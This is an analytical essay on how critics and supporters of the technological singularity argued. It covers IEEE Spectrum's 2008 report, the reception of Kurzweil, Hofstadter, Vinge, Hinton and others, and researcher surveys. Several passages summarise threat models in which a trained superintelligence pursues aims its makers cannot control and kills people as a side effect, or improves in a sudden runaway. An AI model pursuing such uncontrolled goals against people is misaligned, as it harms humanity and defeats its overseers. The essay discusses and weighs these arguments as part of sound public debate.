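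| Witness | Chance of making the claim if it is true | Chance of making it if it is false | Probability of the claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly reliable | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| Somewhat biased | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.27 |
| Completely biased | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| Speaking against her own interest | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.79 |

Exposing her bias only cancels her testimony, though it can feel like a refutation because it cuts the outsider's estimate by more than half. To lower the estimate below 20 per cent, a critic would need evidence about the machine, or a witness who is more likely to make the claim when it is false than when it is true.

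The last row shows why a statement against the speaker's own interests is such strong evidence. Speakers usually keep quiet even when such a statement is true, but they hardly ever make it when it is false.

When anyone can check an argument's premises, the reader doesn't need to take the author's word for them. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, for example, Robin Hanson derives a doubling time of 250,000 years under foraging from a rise in the human population from about 10,000 to about 4 million over some 2 million years. That is a 400-fold increase, or between eight and nine doublings, so each took about 230,000 years. A reader can do this sum without knowing anything about Hanson's character or motives. The sum doesn't show that growth was steady, but Hanson states that assumption openly, and a reader can question it without discussing him.

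Even so, bias can matter when every premise is true, because an author chooses which evidence to present. Suppose a forecaster looks at twenty unrelated historical trends, none of which is really accelerating, and each has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to accelerate. The probability that at least one will appear to is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. If the forecaster publishes only that one, readers who check the figures will find nothing wrong with them. A suspicion of bias is useful here because it prompts readers to ask how many other trends the forecaster tried. The strength of the evidence depends on that number rather than on the suspicion itself.

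Many forecasts also depend on judgement that nobody can check yet. Fisher and Severini argue that disagreements about the long-term future of AI are mostly not about the technologies themselves but about how technological change works, which they consider a subjective, philosophical matter. If they are right, personal criticism has a bigger legitimate role in this debate than in a debate about a mathematical proof. Anyone can check Kurzweil's figures for the price of computing, but his confidence that a new kind of hardware will always arrive in time is partly a judgement, and his hopes could affect it.

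### One magazine's special report

Texts that somebody else selected can help show how critics argued. *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of a large professional association for engineers, published a special report on the singularity in June 2008, before AI companies had hundreds of billions of dollars at stake. The editors said that, with a few exceptions, they had invited people who were not on record as embracing or rejecting the idea. Both supporters and critics contributed.

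The table covers the introduction, six signed articles and four of the short answers that the magazine collected from scientists and engineers under the heading *Tech Luminaries Address Singularity*. It leaves out an article on whether machines could be conscious and a news feature about mapping the brain, because neither is mainly an argument for or against a singularity.

Personal reasons concern believers' wishes, motives or competence, and genetic reasons concern where the belief came from or how it spread. Conceptual reasons concern definitions or faulty inferences, and empirical reasons concern evidence about technology, brains or history. The sorting is this report's own, and another reader might well classify a few entries differently.

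| Author | Personal | Genetic | Conceptual | Empirical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glenn Zorpette, editor | Believers pick convenient dates | The belief continues an old longing to escape death | The extrapolations are specious | Nobody knows how brains produce consciousness |
| Alfred Nordmann, philosopher | Believers engage in wishful thinking | Experts take one another's claims on trust | A trend in one field need not hold in another | Life changed more in his grandmother's time |
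| John Horgan, science writer | The belief is escapism | It is a religious vision | – | Nobody has cracked the brain's code |
| Richard Jones, physicist | – | – | – | Tiny machines would face severe physical obstacles |
| Rodney Brooks, roboticist | – | – | – | Machines lack the abilities of small children |
| Steven Pinker, psychologist | – | – | Imagining a future is not evidence for it | Many imagined futures never arrived |
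| Gordon Moore, co-founder of Intel | – | – | – | Machines lack human bodily skills |
| Jeff Hawkins, engineer | – | – | Intelligence comes largely from training | – |
| Douglas Hofstadter, cognitive scientist | – | – | – | Minds are more complex than believers think |
| Robin Hanson, economist (supporter) | – | – | Human labour is what limits growth | Growth has jumped before |
| Vernor Vinge (supporter) | – | – | – | Computers keep improving, and humans once outran other animals |

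The nine critics gave 18 main reasons between them. Eight were empirical, four were conceptual, three were personal (about the believers) and three were genetic (about the origins of their belief). Zorpette, Nordmann and Horgan gave all six of the personal and genetic reasons, and each of them also gave empirical reasons. The two supporters in the sample used neither personal nor genetic criticism.

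A simple count of reasons doesn't show how much weight each author gave them. Zorpette gave the most weight to a personal reason. In *Waiting for the Rapture*, the introduction to IEEE Spectrum's report, he asks why a mere journalist should question Kurzweil's conclusion that some people now alive will live indefinitely, and answers, "Because we all know it's wrong." He mentions bad reasoning and a poor grasp of neuroscience, but objects "most of all" that believers predict marvels will arrive soon enough to save them.

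Zorpette also remarks that the people who talk about uploading minds usually made their names in fields unrelated to neuroscience or biology. This criticism is personal, but it is fair where readers are relying on a speaker's reputation, since success in one field is little evidence of competence in another. It would not rebut a claim about the brain that came with its own evidence.

Zorpette's complaint about convenient dates is more relevant than it looks, because he and Kurzweil agree on a good deal. Zorpette thinks the brain is a very odd computer and that a conscious machine is only a matter of time. He disputes how soon it will come and whether it will let anybody escape death. Timing is a matter of judgement, so bias would do the most harm there. But Zorpette gives no figures to show that believers' dates depend on their ages, so the charge is only a suspicion.

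Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, accuses believers of "wishful thinking" three times, but most of his article is about evidence. He doubts that technology is accelerating at all. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power before she died in the 1960s. During her life, he says, child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent. Nordmann was born in 1956 and thinks the new technologies of his lifetime, mainly computers and the contraceptive pill, have made much less difference.

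The comparison is unfair to later generations. If 200 in every thousand children die, an 80 per cent fall saves 160, so later medicine can save at most another 40, however quickly it advances. Nordmann also picked the inventions himself. One reader posted a long list of changes since about 1957, including heart pacemakers, satellites, container shipping and the internet. Another joked about the article's illustration, which showed a very large light bulb and a very small personal computer.

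Nordmann is more persuasive about extrapolation. He objects that believers apply Moore's law, which describes computer chips, to biology and the study of the mind as well. His example is brain-controlled devices, which could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 in 2006. Enthusiasts concluded that they would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann answers that using such a device takes great concentration, a limit that the extrapolation leaves out. To remove that limit, researchers would need to know much more about how particular thoughts relate to events in the brain.

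This part of his article could be tested. In 2023 two American teams reported brain implants that let people who could no longer speak intelligibly communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of ordinary conversation. Nordmann was therefore right to reject the date of 2020. But only the early methods required such laborious concentration, since the new implants picked up the signals the brain sends when a person tries to speak. The charge of wishful thinking is much harder to test.

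His genetic argument is also better than most. He says that modern research projects bring together experts from so many fields that each has to accept what the others say. An electronics engineer trusts the physiologist, the physiologist trusts the computer scientist, and all of them want the project to succeed, so he thinks they have little incentive to challenge extravagant claims. This would matter a great deal to anyone who counts endorsements. If three independent experts were each as reliable as the engineer in the earlier example, their agreement would raise the probability from 20 per cent to about 87 per cent, but only to 43 per cent if two of them were repeating the third.

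Nordmann offers no evidence that belief in the singularity spread in this way. The table also shows that experts in several fields did challenge it in print.

In *The Consciousness Conundrum*, John Horgan called the singularity a religious rather than scientific vision. But his main argument is that nobody knew how patterns of electrical pulses in the brain carry thoughts and memories, so nobody could copy a mind into a computer. He wrote that he was 54 and would love to believe in the singularity. If so, he was arguing against his own wishes, which gives his testimony slightly more weight. His main argument is strong against uploading but much weaker against intelligent machines designed without copying a brain.

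Richard Jones argued that people imagine tiny robots as scaled-down ordinary machines, but surfaces at that scale stick together and heat keeps everything shaking. He thought imitating the soft machinery of living cells was more promising. In its subtitle for his article, the magazine stated that such robots "violate the laws of physics". *Which ways to advanced nanotechnology*, a comment from the Foresight Institute, which promotes the technology, contrasts this subtitle with what Jones wrote.

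Rodney Brooks accepted that people would one day create truly intelligent, conscious machines, but he disagreed about the speed. He expected a long period of fits and starts rather than a single event, and he strongly suspected that it wouldn't happen before 2030. He suggested that researchers aim to match a two-year-old's ability to recognise objects and a four-year-old's use of language.

The short answers had little room for argument. Pinker saw "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity", and gave domed cities and jet-pack commuting as examples of imagined futures that never arrived. These examples show that a vivid picture of the future isn't evidence for it, though he could also have listed imagined futures that came true, such as video calls. Moore thought that machines would struggle to match what people can do with their hands and bodies, but admitted that he didn't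 know why he felt so sceptical, which shows that sceptics can also have unexplained feelings about the future.

Hawkins came closest to answering Good's argument. He thought that machines would become intelligent but that no runaway would follow, because intelligence depends largely on experience and training in a particular field, and training takes time even for a machine.

Hanson's article contains a partial answer. Copying a machine mind would be cheap, so a company could train a few machines intensively and make many copies of the best. That removes the cost of training each worker, but not the delay before the first machine of each generation is ready. If every generation needed a year of training and was twice as capable as the last, capability would double once a year, and there would be no runaway unless machines learned to train their successors faster.

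Hanson's argument doesn't depend on that runaway. He argues that no improvement to a single industry could greatly speed up the whole economy, because each industry is too small a part of it. Even very advanced nanotechnology would mainly reduce the cost of capital for manufacturing, which then made up less than 10 per cent of US output. But about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so machines that could replace human workers would affect almost everything.

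Hanson pictures the tasks that people do better than machines as dry land and the others as a sea that rises as machines improve. Until now, machines have mostly raised the value of the work left on land, just as cheap cars created well-paid jobs for car designers while ruining saddle makers. But if much of the remaining land is a plateau, a small rise will flood most of it at once. Hanson expects a plateau if the machines are simulated human brains, since they would be about equally good at most human tasks. Companies could then make new workers far faster than people can raise children, and the cost of those workers would fall with the price of computing.

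Hanson supports this with the two earlier jumps in growth that he calls singularities. Two cases are not many, and he admits that it would be foolish to confidently expect past patterns to continue. The magazine made him sound surer than he was. His last draft said people might be amazed by their grandchildren's economy, but the printed version said they would be.

The issue ended with Vinge's contribution. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity* reproduces a passage from it in which he imagines a research group that finally gets an experiment right and transforms the world within hours. He repeats his old comparison with the arrival of human beings and adds that malicious software can spread extremely quickly, citing the Slammer worm of January 2003, which infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet in about ten minutes. But the worm was only copying itself,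 so its speed doesn't show how quickly a program could become more intelligent.

### Whether critics tried to end the debate

Eden complained in 2016 that criticism of worries over AI was unusual in that it "delegitimises the debate". He meant that critics made the subject seem unworthy of discussion, and so led the public to think that experts disagreed about whether it mattered. He also granted that critics of the singularity had made "many valid arguments".

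The special report is an imperfect test of this complaint because it appeared eight years earlier and several of its authors were mainly interested in immortality, whereas Eden was writing about the risks of AI. Still, it shows how far critics had already gone in treating the subject as illegitimate.

Three of the nine did so to some extent. Zorpette complained about a "drumbeat of respectful and essentially credulous articles", and wrote that editors lose self-respect when they publish stories about UFOs but not when they publish stories about the singularity. Horgan wanted scientists and engineers to work on serious problems such as poverty and climate change instead of indulging in fantasies. Nordmann said that societies should debate the problems that technology was already causing.

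The last two complaints are about priorities, and they aren't necessarily unfair. If the singularity is extremely unlikely, it makes sense to spend time on something else. But that advice depends on the arguments about how likely it is and can't replace them. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst's rule would allow Nordmann to call a subject a distraction, as long as he lets the other side explain why it isn't.

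Zorpette regretted that the singularity debate was "too rarely a real argument", and he gave Hanson and Vinge space to explain the other side. The other six critics in the table discussed the idea on its merits, though some did so in only a few sentences. Eden's complaint therefore fits a third of the critics, and only in part.

Religion is more prominent in the magazine's presentation of the report than in the critics' reasons. The press release lists nine pieces, two with "Rapture" in their titles, and describes a third, a guide to people in the debate, as a scorecard of "true believers, atheists, and agnostics". A reader who saw only this list would think the report was largely about religion, but eight of the critics' 18 main reasons were empirical and only two compared the singularity with religious or otherworldly longings.

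Eden's evidence is also selective. He quotes some harsh headlines and insults but doesn't count how many critics wrote that way. He also reports that nobody who took part in his 2009 and 2010 conference sessions argued that people should ignore the risks of AI, but people who thought the subject worthless would have been unlikely to attend.

Eden's other complaint, that critics often attacked claims that careful supporters weren't making, fits the special report better. The blog post *IEEE Spectrum issue on the Singularity* (2008) noted that the report's contributors directed most of their scorn at immortality, uploading and uncontrollable AI, and it treated these topics as emotional distractions from the real issues. Zorpette acknowledged that some versions of the singularity "dispense with the life-everlasting stuff", but attacked the version that includes it. Apart from Hawkins's short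 answer, the critics in the table gave very little attention to whether machines that design better machines would set off runaway improvement.

This wasn't true of all later critics. Modis, Allen and Greaves, and Thorstad all argued mainly about evidence and reasoning, and Thorstad focused mainly on the runaway. The 2008 count doesn't apply to them, or to the newspaper columns and social-media posts that Eden probably had in mind.

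### What supporters said about the sceptics

Supporters have also explained away their opponents' views. In the passage that *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes, Kurzweil says that people assume progress will continue at its current rate because of "unexamined intuition". He says even those old enough to have seen the pace increase feel as if change always happens at the speed they have experienced most recently.

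There is good evidence that people are bad at judging exponential growth. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 over five years, and asked what it would be five years later. Continuing the pattern gives about 22,000, but most people guessed far less.

So Kurzweil may be right about many casual doubters. But the experiment used numbers that grew exponentially, and critics of the singularity mostly dispute whether the relevant quantity does. Modis's case for a ceiling, for example, did not rest on an intuition that growth is linear. Kurzweil's explanation of doubt is a genetic argument, and it has the same limits as the claim that he believes in the singularity because he fears death. To his credit, he offers it alongside a large amount of historical data.

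Some of Nordmann's readers relied more heavily on personal criticism. One wrote that "linear thinking comes naturally to us, exponential thinking does not", and accused Nordmann of refusing to take his head out of the sand. But Nordmann had discussed the exponential growth of computing at length. He denied that it would last for ever or extend to other fields, and someone who understands exponentials can doubt both claims. Another reader said that Nordmann seemed unable to take criticism, citing the website's moderation of comments.

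"Luddite" is another common insult in arguments about technology, though it doesn't always come from supporters of the singularity. The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, fearing for their livelihoods. Eden reports that an American think-tank called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites" for warning about AI. Yet both men took the central idea of the singularity seriously, since they thought machines might surpass people. The label was also odd for Musk because he had made his fortune from technology. Whether he liked machines in general had no bearing on whether a superintelligent one would be dangerous.

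Kurzweil's critics had been calling him a believer, and in 2005 he made a religious comparison of his own, describing opposition to any change in human nature as "fundamentalist humanism". The phrase applies to people who oppose human enhancement on principle, as some do, but not to those who merely doubt that the technology will work.

Eden also insulted his opponents, in a report that asked for a reasoned debate. He concluded that the issues were too important for "pundits, amateurs, and opinionated philistines" to speculate about. Earlier, he compared the dispute over AI with the "so called 'debates' on climate change and genetic engineering", and said that experts agree about the timing of human-level AI much more than the public thinks. The comparison makes the sceptics look like people who deny settled science, yet Eden also said that nobody is clear what artificial intelligence means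 and that the debate has barely begun.

The best reply to Nordmann came from the reader who had posted the long list of inventions. This reader pointed out that a history of accelerating technology would support the singularity but isn't necessary for it. The singularity depends on whether people can build an AI that improves itself, and a century of slow progress beforehand wouldn't prevent that. If this is right, Nordmann could be right about his grandmother and still be wrong about the singularity.

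## How the singularity's best-known authors affected its reception

For about ten years the press treated the singularity and Ray Kurzweil as almost the same subject. A novelist, a famous physicist and a pioneer of neural networks made overlapping claims but often got a different reception. Their reputations probably explain part of the difference, but their claims also differed, and so did what AI could do when they made them.

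### Kurzweil as the public face

Kurzweil's career gave people a reason to listen to him. As a teenager he appeared on a television game show and played a piano piece composed by a computer he had programmed. In the 1970s he built a machine that read printed text aloud to blind people. The musician Stevie Wonder bought one, and their friendship led to a synthesizer that imitated acoustic instruments unusually well. MIT Technology Review's *The Story of the 21st Century* (2000) introduced him as a "mild-mannered inventor" whose forecasts some people considered accurate.

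Kurzweil's record made at least one influential person take machine intelligence more seriously. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had considered sentient robots science fiction until he heard Kurzweil argue in 1998 that they were a near possibility. Kushner (2009) reports in the *Rolling Stone* profile *When Humans & Machines Merge* that Joy was taken aback partly because Kurzweil had already shown that he could imagine the future and build it. Joy responded with a famous essay in *Wired* about the dangers, so Kurzweil's reputation helped to spread alarm as well as hope.

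Journalists were at least as interested in Kurzweil's private life as in his ideas. His father Fredric, a composer and conductor, died of heart disease in 1970, aged 58. Kurzweil kept 50 boxes of his father's letters, music and bills. He hoped that a future AI would combine them with DNA from the grave and the memories of people who had known his father, to bring him back in some form. In 2009 Kurzweil, then 61, was taking 150 supplements a day and selling his own line with the physician Terry Grossman. He planned to have his body frozen if he died too soon. That year he also launched Singularity University with Peter Diamandis, the founder of the X Prize. Despite its name, it was a nine-week summer programme, and it later sold courses to executives and investors.

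Kushner describes Kurzweil's waxen skin and his collection of at least 300 cat statues before any of his arguments, and ends by asking what Kurzweil would say to his resurrected father. Lyons (2009), in the *Newsweek* profile *I, Robot*, complains of his "flat, robotic monotone" and quotes an unnamed colleague who thought Kurzweil was going through "the single most public midlife crisis" of any man ever. Kurzweil had talked openly about his father and his pills, so the profiles were not prying. The details are a fair reason for caution about his promises of immortality, but not about his figures for the price of computing.

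More usefully, Lyons also checked Kurzweil's old forecasts. In the late 1990s Kurzweil had predicted that by 2009 the economy would still be booming, one American company would be worth more than a trillion dollars, and a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations per second. In fact there was a financial crisis, no company was worth that much, and the best supercomputer had only just passed one quadrillion. Lyons called the forecasts "wildly, laughably wrong".

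Kurzweil answered in a letter to the magazine that some of his predictions were only a few years off, and that IBM was building a machine for 2012 that would perform 20 quadrillion calculations per second. It arrived that year. An error by a factor of 20 is smaller than it sounds, since it amounts to only a little over four doublings. The economic forecasts did worse, since the first American company to reach a trillion dollars in market value did so in 2018. Kurzweil also graded his own predictions generously. He had predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing, and he counted the ones people carried in their shirt pockets.

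It was fair to check a forecaster's record, but less fair of Lyons to write that Kurzweil was completely certain he would live for ever. Kurzweil replied that he had claimed only a good chance, and had said he could get an incurable disease tomorrow.

Kurzweil's admirers also relied on personal considerations. Bill Gates called him the best person he knew at predicting the future of AI, and a long *New York Times* article listed rich and clever people who took the singularity seriously. John Horgan, who had attacked the idea in *IEEE Spectrum*, replied in his *Scientific American* article "Singularity Schtick" that he also knew smart, accomplished Catholics and Buddhists, and that this did not make resurrection or reincarnation any more credible. This is a good answer to an argument from endorsements, though Gates's opinion deserved a little more weight because he knew a lot about computers.

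Horgan then made the opposite mistake. He recalled that Kurzweil had seemed "all too sincere" when they debated in 2008, but wondered if Kurzweil now made such claims only to sell books, courses and supplements. Horgan's better argument closely resembled the complexity brake that Allen and Greaves later described.

In December 2012 Kurzweil became a director of engineering at Google. AFP's *Famed futurist to direct engineering at Google* (2012) quotes Peter Norvig, the company's research director, who expected Kurzweil's approach to problem-solving to be "incredibly valuable". Three years earlier Norvig had told Kushner that he admired Kurzweil's inventions but had a "wait-and-see reaction" to some of his ideas about the future. He saw no direct link between processing power and the ability to simulate a brain. Norvig could have held both opinions all along. The appointment showed that Google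 valued Kurzweil as an engineer, but it gave readers no reason to accept his date of 2045 for the singularity.

Kurzweil's fame also changed what people thought the singularity was. In February 2011 *Time* put it on the cover with the words "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". Big Think's *Will You Live Forever?* described the cover as the most mainstream endorsement the idea had yet received. Good had not promised immortality, and Vinge had found the prospect troubling. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan admits that his 2008 interview with Yudkowsky went badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was Kurzweil's disciple, although Yudkowsky had published his essay separating the three schools in 2007.

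The confusion persists in The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, a review of his 2024 book, which credits Kurzweil with naming Good's intelligence explosion the "Singularity", although Vinge had used the word long before him. In other ways the review is more careful than the profiles of 2009. It calls many of his long-range forecasts about computing power remarkably accurate, but his chapters on social and economic disruption weak. That distinction was easier to make once millions of people had talked to ChatGPT. By November 2026 Kurzweil was no longer the idea's only prominent representative. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) placed him among six people, including Sam Altman and Anthropic's head Dario Amodei, and discussed him only in connection with merging with machines.

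### Hofstadter's two verdicts

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about how a self can arise from lifeless matter. His criticism of the singularity was hard for believers to dismiss because he agreed that a machine could in principle match the human mind.

Hofstadter gave his best-known opinion of Kurzweil and Moravec in an interview quoted in the forum comment *Have you for example asked Douglas Hofstadter why he isn’t doing everything*. He compared reading them to being served very good food blended with dog excrement. He called their books "an intimate mixture of rubbish and good ideas", and said the two were hard to disentangle because both men were smart. Taken literally, this is advice to check each claim separately, but the comparison would probably put most people off the books entirely. The comment used Hofstadter's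 view as a reason to doubt the Singularity Institute's warnings about AI.

Hofstadter wanted his doubts to be right. In a passage quoted in Rough Type's *Hofstadter on AI*, he says he is "very glad" that AI still has a very long way to go. He enjoyed laughing at the rigid behaviour of the programs he designed with his students, because it reminded him how subtle the human mind is. Anyone who attributed Kurzweil's forecasts to his fear of death could as easily have attributed Hofstadter's doubts to his dread of clever machines.

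In 2023 Hofstadter told the podcaster Amy Jo Kim that his beliefs were collapsing. He had expected machines to take hundreds of years to come anywhere near the human mind. In the transcript Kim published, *Doug Hofstadter*, he gave several reasons for changing his mind. Programs had beaten the best players at chess and then at Go, and had gone on to translate, answer hard questions and write poetry. He had also come to think that words have meaning when a system uses them in a way that consistently tracks the world, as chatbots increasingly did. He reasoned that if there was meaning, there were ideas, and therefore thinking and some degree of consciousness.

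They still made absurd mistakes. He had seen ChatGPT "prove" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, although n = 1 gives 4, which is even. But he thought machines might be far more intelligent than people in five years, or perhaps twenty, and this terrified him.

Hofstadter's best reason is the list of fallen barriers. He had judged how far away AI was by which tasks seemed to need a mind, and that method had failed repeatedly. A weaker reason is his astonishment that deep thinking could come from networks whose signals travel in only one direction, without the loops he had considered essential to a self. A reader of *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a forum post about the interview, pointed out that a chatbot does have a loop, because it takes in its own output after every word, though others thought this loop was very narrow. Hofstadter also didn't explain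 why machines would go on to surpass people by a huge margin. He mostly inferred it from how fast they were improving.

Douglas Hofstadter's change of mind was less sudden than it looked. It seemed sudden because only a year earlier he had published some of GPT-3's silliest answers, including a record time for crossing the English Channel on foot. But his former student Melanie Mitchell describes a 2014 meeting at Google where he told engineers that he was terrified of what they might achieve.

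The forum post notes that many people had trusted Hofstadter as an authority when he was negative about this kind of AI. Those who relied on his judgement then should also give some weight to his new opinion, unless they argue that his earlier reasons were good and his new ones are bad, which requires examining the reasons. Some of his new allies had also explained away his earlier views. One reader recalled deciding, after Hofstadter spoke at a Singularity Summit, that he must believe the mind was impossible to understand. Another objected that Hofstadter had always thought the mind was just very complicated physics.

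In *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, Horgan (2025) asked Hofstadter whether he took the singularity seriously. Hofstadter answered that it was "very possible" and that he was very frightened. In about 1993 he had written an essay called "Who will be we, in 2493?", on whether our mechanical successors would count as "us". A few years later he changed the date in the title to 2093, and by the 2025 interview he was wondering about 2033.

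### Vinge the novelist

Vinge had published the main argument long before Kurzweil's 2005 book, predicting an earlier date for the singularity and a darker outcome. But unlike Kurzweil, he had no pill regimen or university for journalists to write about, and people mostly judged him as a fiction writer. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor* discusses his novels at length, praising their acuteness and criticising their coldness, but gives his 1993 paper one sentence. When he died in March 2024, Locus' *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024) said that he was noted for introducing the singularity and known for his gripping stories.

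But he could hardly avoid the subject. Jayme Lynn Blaschke began an interview with him for the magazine *Strange Horizons* by apologising for a question that every interviewer asked, and then asked him to explain the singularity.

Vinge built the plots of his novels around the difficulty of imagining superhuman minds. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), travellers who must solve a murder arrive in the far future and find that humanity has evolved into something else and abandoned the Earth. *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) divides the galaxy into zones with different physical laws, which allow godlike intelligence only at the edge and leave room elsewhere for characters readers can understand.

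Readers received Vinge respectfully, partly because they could enjoy a novel about the end of the human era without deciding whether it would happen. Being a novelist protected him from the charge that he was selling immortality, but it also made it easy to call his forecast science fiction.

### Giving up the word, or keeping it

Kurzweil, the investor Peter Thiel and the Singularity Institute founded the Singularity Summit in 2006. The institute, where Yudkowsky worked, aimed mainly to ensure that superhuman AI did no harm, but visitors did not always notice this. Mic's *Human Immortality* described the seventh summit, in October 2012, as a gathering of several hundred futurists who expected everyone to live for ever.

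It was the last summit the institute ran. In December 2012 it sold the event to Singularity University, and the next month it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute explained that it had agreed to change its name as part of the sale, so that people would stop confusing it with Singularity University. The new name did sound more like a research centre, but the institute did not present the change as a break with Kurzweil. Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded, kept the word "singularity". Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, also avoided the word.

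Amnon Eden and his colleagues kept the word "singularity" and tried to make it respectable. They organised a track on the subject at the European Conference on Computing and Philosophy, in Barcelona in July 2009 and in Munich in October 2010. Eden recalls that speakers tried out methods for estimating risks and asked whether a race to build AI would resemble the Cold War. The organisers concluded that nobody had yet properly debated the idea on its merits, so in 2010 they invited well-known experts on opposing sides to write for a book. By Eden's account, they asked almost every scientist and philosopher who had studied the subject.

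The editors had planned to call the book *The Singularity Hypothesis*, but published it as *Singularity Hypotheses*, a better fit for a subject with so many versions. The first three parts covered machine superintelligence, the risks it poses and human enhancement, and the fourth was given to critics. A short rebuttal followed each essay, usually from someone known to disagree, which made it harder for personal criticism to go unchallenged. When Proudfoot and the Bringsjords called the singularity a faith, opponents replied directly after their essays.

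Neither approach stopped the mockery. In 2016 Eden was still complaining about articles illustrated with the Terminator's face, and about critics who attributed film plots to authors who had explicitly rejected them. Serious interest in AI risk did grow after 2012, but researchers had just discovered how well large neural networks could recognise images, so the change of name may have contributed very little.

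### Hawking and Hinton

In spring 2014 Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published an article on superintelligent machines, using the new film *Transcendence* as the occasion. They repeated Good's argument, credited Vinge with the word "singularity", and warned that dismissing the idea as science fiction might be the worst mistake in history. *The Independent* named only Hawking in its headline. He was by far the most famous of the four, but only Russell worked on AI; the other three were physicists.

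If the press had listened to people according to their knowledge of AI, Kurzweil should have been better received than Hawking. Zorpette's complaint in *IEEE Spectrum* about people who had made their names in unrelated fields fits Hawking much better than Kurzweil, who had spent decades teaching machines to recognise letters and speech. But Hawking and his co-authors gave no date, did not promise eternal life and asked only for more research on the risks, and a non-expert's claim can deserve more belief than an expert's when it is more cautious.

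Geoffrey Hinton had both fame and expertise when he left Google in May 2023 and warned people about modern neural networks, which his own work had done much to make possible. He said he used to think machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He had misjudged timing before, saying in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would read scans better within five years. Yann LeCun, who had shared computing's highest award with Hinton for the same kind of research, called the fear that AI would take over the world "preposterously ridiculous", so people could not settle the matter by reputation alone.

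Warnings from eminent people are also not always independent of each other. Hofstadter said in his podcast interview that he had watched Hinton say he partly regretted his life's work. Mitchell's account shows that Hofstadter was worried years earlier, but Hinton may have made him more certain, or more willing to voice his worry in public.

Two exchanges at the White House in 2023 can be compared more closely because they were only two months apart. In late March, Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* that everyone on Earth would die if companies went on as they were. When a reporter asked the press secretary about this the next day, others in the room laughed. At the end of May, Hinton, Hassabis, Altman and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A reporter asked about that too, and the press secretary answered soberly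 that AI was very powerful and that companies had to deal with its risks.

AI had hardly changed between the two questions, since GPT-4 came out before the first, so the names behind the warnings probably mattered. But Yudkowsky had predicted certain death and proposed that governments be ready to bomb illegal data centres, while the statement described only a risk. By May the press had also had two months to get used to the subject.

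### The book of 2025

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers train modern AI systems rather than designing them part by part, so nobody can choose exactly what the systems will want. In their view, a superintelligence with the wrong aims would use the world's resources to pursue them, and people would die as a side effect. Because they think there would be no second try, they want an international ban on building superintelligence.

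Some of the response was about the authors. *The New York Times* profiled Yudkowsky as AI's "prophet of doom", sixteen years after *Rolling Stone* had called Kurzweil the "chief prophet" of a techno-rapture. The *Times* reviewer, Stephen Marche, compared the book to a Scientology manual, and reading it to being stuck with irritating students on their first magic mushrooms. These comparisons may be a fair warning about the prose, but they don't help anyone decide whether training gives machines aims that their makers can't control. The publisher also relied on personal reputations, advertising the book with praise from the actor Stephen Fry and the economist Ben Bernanke.

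Other reviewers kept the two questions separate. Adam Becker, who had described Silicon Valley's beliefs as a kind of salvation, accepted in *The Atlantic* that Yudkowsky and Soares were earnest and not out for money, but thought they were wrong and had failed to make a scientific case from evidence. In the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier objected that their claim about having only one try depends on AI leaping suddenly from weaker than people to far stronger. If it improves gradually, engineers can learn from failures that don't kill everyone. She thought they had defended the sudden leap much more thoroughly in earlier writings than in the book. This is the old dispute about Chalmers's third premise, which matters regardless of the authors' personalities.

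### The argument without a name on it

A survey can show what researchers think of an argument when they aren't told who made it. In a 2016 survey, published in 2017, Katja Grace and colleagues asked people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences about a version of the intelligence explosion argument, which they attributed only to "some people". The argument was that once AI did nearly all research and development, progress would speed up, and within five years technology might be advancing more than ten times as fast.

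| How likely is the argument to be broadly correct? | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Quite likely | 12% |
| Likely | 17% |
| About even | 21% |
| Unlikely | 24% |
| Quite unlikely | 26% |

Half of the researchers surveyed in 2016 thought the argument had at least an even chance of being right, so support was much wider than Horgan's description of a "cult" suggested. When the group repeated the survey in 2022, the median answer was "about even", and in 2023 slightly more than half gave the argument at least an even chance. Researchers' opinions had barely changed in seven years, despite the release of ChatGPT and Hinton's warning. However, only about a fifth of the people approached in 2016 replied, and fewer replied to the later surveys. The researchers were also judging a modest version of the idea, which did not include immortality or a date.

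The public careers of famous authors can't show how much their names mattered, because too much else was different.

| Who | When | Known for | Main message | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | 1993 | Novels | The human era may end by about 2030 | Play strong chess |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Inventions | People will merge with machines by 2045 | Beat the world chess champion |
| Hawking and co-authors | 2014 | Physics | Somebody should study the risks | Recognise objects in photographs |
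| Hinton | 2023 | Neural networks | Machines may soon be cleverer than people | Hold a conversation and write code |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 2025 | Warnings about AI | Governments must stop it | Solve olympiad mathematics problems |

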